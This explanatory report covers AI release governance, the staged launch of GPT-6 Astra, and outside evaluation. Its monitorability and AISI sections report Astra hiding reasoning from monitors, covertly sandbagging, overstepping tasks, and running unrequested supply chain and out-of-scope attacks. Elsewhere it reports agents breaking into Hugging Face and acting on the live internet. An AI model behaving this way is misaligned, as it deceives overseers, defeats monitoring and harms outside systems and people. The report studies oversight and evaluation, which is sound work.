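The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee severe risks, because that subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's models there. OpenAI does not explain in its governance framework whether the Irish directors could block a European launch on their own.

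The power to reverse a launch decision is most useful before the model is released. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that someone carried out in the meantime. If it has published the weights, it can't get them back, so a board that acts a week late can't in practice reverse the release.

A committee also needs members who know what to ask. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's non-profit board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable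 behavior and results". His appointment is some evidence that the committee has members who will speak plainly, but it reveals little about how often the committee intervenes, since its discussions are private.

Directors depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and the SAG. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may judge their conduct differently.

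The letter is relevant here even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework and promises to investigate. This channel works only if employees believe they can use it without losing their jobs. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, which would help employees whether or not the dismissals were justified.

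### Advice, approval and veto

An easy way to tell advice, approval and veto apart is to ask what happens if the reviewer says nothing. People often treat the three as degrees of the same thing.

If the reviewer only gives advice, the decision-maker can go ahead with or without an answer. If the release needs the reviewer's approval, it can't go ahead until the reviewer gives it. If the reviewer has a veto, the release can go ahead unless the reviewer says no. A power to reverse the decision works like a veto, but it is used after the decision and possibly after the launch.

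Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, its safety group learns that red-teamers can still get past the model's refusals after an hour's work. If the group only advises, the CEO can postpone the launch, restrict access or accept the risk and go ahead. If the launch needs the group's approval, the company can't release the model until the members agree, even if absences delay their decision. If the group has a veto, the launch goes ahead on Thursday unless the group objects, so it needs to receive the red-teamers' findings before then.

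By this test, the SAG advises on launches, leadership approves them, and the SSC can veto them under the 2025 terms. The sign-off for a release therefore comes from the CEO or the CEO's delegate, not from a favourable SAG recommendation. At NASA, the flight readiness poll is advice to the chair, while the final poll before launch requires everyone's approval.

A formal veto can be weak if the CEO can replace the person who holds it. That person may hesitate to use it, or the CEO may appoint someone who never would. A reviewer who can only advise can still have a lot of influence if the CEO knows that an ignored warning will become public. When judging how much weight to give a safety approval, it helps to know whether the release could have gone ahead without it, who appoints the reviewer, and who would have learned of a refusal.

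### How other companies divide the roles

METR lists accountability as a common element of frontier safety policies, meaning internal and external oversight intended to make companies follow those policies. The companies agree much less on who should make the final decision.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together determined whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether to deploy it. The Responsible Scaling Officer was a staff member whose job was to make sure the company designed and carried out the policy well. If the two chose to proceed, they first had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors,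 and eventually most of them.

Under that policy, the board and the Trust had to be told about a launch beforehand, though neither had to approve it. Appendix B does not guarantee OpenAI's board the same notice. The second signature is also some safeguard, although the officer was a senior employee and so not independent of the company. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so anyone relying on these roles should check the current text.

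Google DeepMind left the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level could become generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. The company named several councils that might review its response to a dangerous model, including its AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders could not tell from the framework which council would decide on a particular model. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

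| | OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares | Staff who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Staff who write similar reports | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who recommends | The SAG | Internal and outside experts may comment | No separate adviser named |
| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
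| Who can reverse | The board; the SSC can also halt a release | The board, through its general authority; the policy itself requires only notice | Google's management, through its general authority |
| What the company publishes | Test results, reasoning for the decision and, above "High", safeguards | Summaries of the reports | A model card |

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team decided whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision on a recommendation to deploy. Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. In August 2025, xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, a different job from approving a launch.

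### Should the chief executive have the last word?

The best argument for letting an executive decide is that everyone then knows whom to hold responsible. When a committee of twelve approves a release that goes badly, each member can blame the other eleven, but a CEO who accepted the residual risk in writing can't shift responsibility that way.

Executives can also act on a warning in ways that a safety committee can't. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. It had also paused about two weeks of training. An advisory group could have recommended both measures, but only someone in charge of the budget and the schedule could order them. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes give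 up a lot of computing and training time for safety. However, they made them after a model had broken into another company's systems, and it is harder to give up as much when the only evidence is a worrying test result.

Giving safety reviewers a veto has its own drawbacks. They would get the blame for an accident but little credit for a useful release, so they might refuse too often. A delay can also do harm. If a model could help defenders find and fix security flaws, holding it back leaves those flaws in place for longer.

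The person who accepts the risk also answers for revenue and the schedule. The harm from a delay is easy to see, because customers go to a competitor or a team misses its target. Launching may carry a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt people outside the company, and nobody can estimate that risk well. Even an honest CEO could therefore give too much weight to the harm from a delay. At OpenAI, the CEO also chooses the advisers and decides each year whether to keep them. Even if no adviser is ever punished for opposing a launch, the CEO may tend to pick people with a similar tolerance for risk.

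There is some evidence that commercial pressure affects safety work, but it is hard to weigh. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held hearings on AI safety and published its findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Former employees told the committee about commercial pressures, and about contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

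California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further and sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is an allegation, and former employees who agree to testify may not be typical of those who leave. Neither source shows that a CEO overruled a safety group on a particular launch, though OpenAI could keep such a case private under its publication rules.

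A second opinion can guard against honest mistakes as well as commercial pressure. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. That sounds more like an honest mistake than a decision to put money first, and an executive with no interest in revenue could have made it too. A reviewer who started from different assumptions might have caught it, if somebody had asked for a review.

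Some remedies would leave the decision with the CEO but make it easier to see. OpenAI could publish the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with each system card and explain any departure from it. This would take little work and would not delay a launch. It might make the SAG's members more guarded in what they write, but NASA's engineers have recorded their dissent for years. OpenAI could also let the board appoint the SAG's chair, so that the CEO's main adviser would not owe the job to the CEO.

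A stronger remedy would be to require the SSC's approval for the most dangerous class of models, such as those at the "Critical" threshold. The SSC can already halt a release, but a launch can go ahead if the committee does nothing. Under an approval rule, it would have to review the evidence before each of these launches. This would cause delays, and directors who meet a few times a year would need staff and expertise to do it well.

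Other proposals would let a body outside the company block a launch. The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a deployment, pause high-risk training and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations on the same day, 18 November 2026. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

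The British regulator could stop a model before its release, while the Californian shutdown order would mostly apply to one already running. For a model whose weights are public, only the power to block release would be of much use. Both are still proposals. A regulator could also lack the skills to assess a new model, or give in to a government that wants its country to stay ahead.

On balance, the arguments for executive control support letting the CEO approve a launch more than they support preventing anyone else from blocking it. Accountability requires one identifiable person to accept the risk, and that person can still do so if others can object. Speed matters a great deal when a company has to withdraw a model or fix a flaw, but a launch is rarely an emergency. The worry about excessive caution is more serious, and it is a reason to limit any veto to the few releases that could do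 severe harm. For those releases, it makes sense to give the veto to someone the CEO can't dismiss.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could change who recommends, decides and can overrule at the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI announced that day concerned stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and research into how its systems reason. It announced no change to the roles of the SAG, the CEO or the board.

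OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. In 2025, it had expected to update the document before any model reached the "Critical" level, but it rated Astra under the old text. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI still mentioned both the SAG and the SSC, but it wrote only that the SAG may review such determinations, whereas under Appendix B the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. A short post is weak evidence that the rule has changed, but the difference is worth checking when the new text appears.

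A proposed change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the same approval chain that it might alter. The SAG reviews the change and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse that decision. The CEO therefore makes the initial decision on changes to rules that limit the CEO's own authority. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, by contrast, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust.

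OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote for regulators, has a stricter procedure than the Preparedness Framework. The company must present material updates to the SSC and the directors of OpenAI Ireland, and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. But the governance framework refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on a deployment. When the new Preparedness Framework comes out, the first passages to compare are those on who appoints the SAG, whether leadership can still act without it, and whether the SSC must hear about a launch beforehand.

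## Approval with conditions: the release of GPT-6 Astra

Most approvals of frontier models are conditional because reviewers approve a model together with its safeguards, for a particular group of users. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds that the safeguards sufficiently minimise a risk, the finding holds only while those safeguards are running. An unconditional approval would make sense for a model that could do little harm without any safeguards, but OpenAI no longer rates its main models as that safe. It rated even GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its September 2026 generation, "High" in both cybersecurity and biology.

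Conditions also let a company give defenders a dangerous skill without giving it to attackers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, with every common type of condition.

### The conditions in use

The simplest condition is to release the model to a limited group of users first. If it has a flaw, fewer people can exploit it, and staff can fix it before the next group gets access. This works only if the company leaves enough time between groups to learn from each one.

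Verified access gives specialists abilities that other customers don't get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Each person must also turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer refusals for defensive work. Anyone who doesn't gets standard access. The security requirement makes sense because an attacker who steals a vetted account gains its permissions.

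Astra's refusals limit what users without Daybreak Blue can do. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone can use a flaw to break in. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cyber requests. The risks of the two versions are so different that approval of one shouldn't count as approval of the other.

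OpenAI continues to monitor Astra for misuse and misalignment after launch. To catch misuse, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model blocks the dangerous answers. To catch misalignment, another system checks an agent's reasoning and actions for things the user never asked for, such as deleting files or copying private data. This system can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI concedes that harm can happen before it intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, a developer interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another developer interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can send an alert about them but can't link them to earlier requests or pause the work.

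The last condition is the power to withdraw access. OpenAI can watch an account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, remove its advanced cyber or biology abilities, or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's interface can label each user's traffic, so OpenAI can cut off one user without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because defenders and attackers often behave alike.

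### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of 6 August 2026, was that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), based on expert assessments and on tests over the previous few days that had shown strong programming and hacking skills. It announced stricter controls for work on the model, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encrypted weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Astra wasn't on sale, and OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. The public knew about the suspected danger almost four weeks before the launch.

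On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI later explained that the pause had followed the July breach of Hugging Face and that the company had used the time to harden its training systems. The pause was not a result of the cyber finding of 7 August, which added further requirements. Any work involving Astra now needed the strictest level of security, and monitoring had to cover all use of Astra with tools.

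A significant number of Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It also published a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule is specific enough to test against events such as the incident of 20 September, when an agent's training job kept running for more than two hours after the alert.

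On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

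Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded in up to 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

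The expert-led tests are more convincing because they match the threshold's wording more closely. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and it could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, though the experts then found that the test build lacked some production protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

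One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could probably have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

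### The approval and the rollout

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards had to address both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without being asked. On a set of attacks written to defeat earlier models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test excluded the public product's classifiers, so it measured only one layer of protection. OpenAI itself also found new ways to bypass the safeguards and get help with exploits. It added protections against them and kept testing.

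On 1 September, customers still couldn't use Astra. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the broad version was "coming soon" and that OpenAI declined to give a date. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

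OpenAI released the model on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers followed days later. The first organisations had the full production cyber safeguards switched on, so they didn't get a less restricted model. OpenAI staged access to Astra's most dangerous skills separately from access to the model itself.

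In the system card, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report had informed both the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This is more than the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to publish, and it suggests that the advisers and leadership agreed. But OpenAI didn't name the person who made the determination or say whether any SAG member had objected.

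Sam Altman's apology for a "messy" rollout was about access. OpenAI restricted cyber work to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers, and it had already slowed the release to add safety testing. A customer waiting for a model can't tell whether the delay comes from a safeguard or a badly organised launch. Complaints about the wait are therefore poor evidence that the safety process failed, and a smoother launch would not have shown that it worked.

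### Did OpenAI have to halt development?

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Yet some work on Astra continued throughout August.

OpenAI didn't argue in detail that it had complied, but what it published makes its position fairly clear. On 7 August, it announced the possible Critical rating together with a list of controls, and paused only the work that didn't meet them. By 18 August, some training and tests met the new requirements and were running, while other work waited. By 1 September, when it made the rating definite, it considered the safeguards good enough for release. On this reading, the rule requires OpenAI to specify the protections, and work that meets them can then continue.

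The word "specified" supports that reading, and stopping everything would have stopped the tests needed to find out how dangerous Astra was. But that reading makes the rule much weaker than "halt" suggests. If a company can publish a list of controls on the day it announces the danger, the halt may end as soon as it begins. OpenAI was still "implementing" the controls on 7 August, and eleven days later it had defined the stronger requirements for research but had only started to put them in place.

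OpenAI might answer that the rule didn't apply until 1 September, because a model that may be Critical isn't yet a Critical model. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its controls met the Critical standard. Its August posts name many kinds of control but contain few requirements as measurable as the 30-minute rule, so an outsider can't repeat the judgement. The pauses were real and expensive, so they are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it stopped because the framework required it to.

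eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* raised a different concern: what happens when a model becomes more capable while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor? This also bears on the halt rule, because monitoring was one of the controls OpenAI relied on to keep working.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Astra usually writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI's monitors read this text because it can reveal an intention that the actions alone would not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published at launch, listed the decline in monitorability among the seven most important facts about the release.

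Part of the decline is because Astra's reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and sometimes empty, which gives a monitor less to read. Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning, so it could in principle leave out a plan. OpenAI tested this control by giving models problems along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%.

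In another test, staff told Astra to attack a decoy system. When they added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see its actions caught all of these attacks.

The results for sandbagging were worse. When staff told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor designed to detect this from the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly.

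The sandbagging tests make a low score less reassuring than it was for earlier models. This matters because OpenAI placed Astra below "Critical" in biology and below "High" in AI self-improvement partly because of low scores. The tests measured how well Astra can sandbag when told to, and they don't show that it held back in those evaluations. They also don't undermine the Critical cyber rating, since a model can't get a high score by sandbagging.

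The results for long plans were more reassuring. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while working on a programming task. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the attempt. OpenAI inferred that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the main risk comes from harmful tasks that need little written reasoning.

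OpenAI released Astra anyway because it regards good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. It had evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests built around the Hugging Face breach, Sol made a substantial attack on a decoy system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' programming work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

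The second comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the model's chain of thought. A model that writes down less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The decoy test avoids this problem because it recorded what the models did. But it covered only two planted services in one kind of task, and the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in the institute's own simulations.

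Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This strengthens the comparison, but the exclusion again covers only awareness that appears in the model's writing.

Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that Astra misbehaves less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. They are weaker evidence that it misbehaves rarely enough to make up for less reliable monitoring, which is what OpenAI had to judge when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It gave no figure for the limit, so a reviewer could not tell from the promise whether OpenAI's next model had crossed it.

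### Questions for any conditional approval

A reviewer should first ask who checks that each condition still holds. For Astra, OpenAI does nearly all of the checking itself. It verifies users, runs the monitors and decides whom to ban. Business customers can receive alerts about possible misalignment and investigate them, which gives some outsiders a partial view. Inside the company, it matters whether the people who check a condition are also responsible for sales, and whether the person who accepted the residual risk is told when a check fails.

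Companies may check some conditions more often than others. Monitoring can run all the time, but a company may verify a customer's identity only once, even if the customer later changes jobs or loses control of the account. Scheduled checks aren't enough, because a new product can change the risk between them. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. The model was the same, but it now worked through long series of tasks in which its permissions could change.

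OpenAI ran new tests for this product and found no severe breaches, but Astra moderately overstepped its task in 8.6% of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. A reviewer relying on the launch tests of 3 September would have missed this. The approval should therefore list the changes that would reopen it, such as a new interface, longer tasks, more tools or a wider group of users.

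Finally, the reviewer should ask what would lead OpenAI to end access to Astra. OpenAI can apply a range of penalties to a single account, though it notes that the thresholds vary between products and will change. The system card explains how OpenAI can stop a conversation or ban a user, but it gives no conditions for suspending the whole release.

A company could include a trigger for suspending a feature in the launch approval. For example, it could require a named executive to suspend the feature if staff can't fix a widely usable jailbreak within two days, or if the monitor stops working for an hour. The right time limits depend on the model and the harm. Without an agreed trigger, someone has to decide whether to suspend the feature during an incident, when customers already depend on the model and the evidence is still incomplete.

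## Checks from outside the company: evaluators, auditors and government clearance

A company that tests its own model, judges the results and enforces its own release conditions can make an honest mistake at any step without anyone noticing. Outsiders can catch some of these mistakes, but "independent review" can refer to three different jobs, and people often treat passing one as passing all three.

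| Who checks | What they look at | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A third-party evaluator | The model's abilities and behaviour, and sometimes its safeguards | Nothing directly; they can warn the company and, if the contract allows, the public |
| An auditor | Records that show whether the company followed its own rules | Nothing directly; a bad report may bring in the board or a regulator |
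| A government | Whatever the company offers or the law entitles officials to see | A release, if a law gives officials that power; otherwise they can only ask |

Suppose a company's rules require staff to pause a training run after a serious alert, but they let it continue. An evaluator could test the finished model for a month without discovering the breach. An auditor with access to the logs could find it in an afternoon and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

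### What an evaluator needs from the company

Testers who can use only the public product mostly learn how well its safeguards work. They need a version with the safeguards switched off to measure what the model itself can do. They also need its chain of thought to find out why the model behaved as it did, and its training data and checkpoints to find out whether training encouraged that behaviour.

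Outside evaluators may also get access to test for some dangers but not others. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for its model Mythos 5.1. The reviewers wanted one because Anthropic's case relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in its own assessment. When a company mentions outside testing, it helps to know which risks the testers examined.

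Testing time matters more as models work for longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a well-defended imitation of a company network and told the models to gain control of its most sensitive part. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have missed at least half of those successes. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

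The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the models might have done better with bigger budgets or a person guiding them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Incident investigators also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

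Evaluators usually see things they can't publish. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the reviewers try to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they have to take METR's word.

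If an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, a missing report could mean that the tests went well, went badly or never happened. Unpublished tests may still have improved the launch decision, but outsiders can't use them as evidence.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and the tokens to run them, but METR can't evaluate a model if the company refuses access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will fund these groups as demand for them grows.

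### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the launch. The institute gave models a security task in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. It looked in particular for supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

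These figures don't predict how often Astra would do this for a customer. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and no live system was at risk. Unclear instructions may also have caused part of the behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and when an automated message told it to decide for itself, it sometimes took this as a yes. Even after AISI made the limits explicit and restricted the task to a list of local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, which is harder to attribute to unclear instructions.

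AISI's main worry about its results was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model might attack more if it believes that nobody can get hurt, or less if it suspects a test. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

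The results rank Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's test with a decoy system, in which Astra never attacked. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's decoy test would have thought that Astra no longer made such attacks.

OpenAI knew of the problem before the launch. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, pointed out that the system card described independent evaluations in which the model behaved this way, but the launch announcement left them out. AISI had no power to stop the release, and its findings could affect the decision only if OpenAI's reviewers took them into account.

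More outside testing wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

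Outside testing can also cause harm. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An evaluator who receives a dangerous model without its safeguards needs containment as good as the developer's, so a company has a fair reason to be selective about which evaluators receive such a model.

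### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

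According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ a good deal.

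| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
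| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | A report on released models only, with redactions |

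Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, says that METR's embedded team works apart from its colleagues. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

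Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the two higher tiers can publish without approval and can publicly challenge redactions, as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed.

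The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

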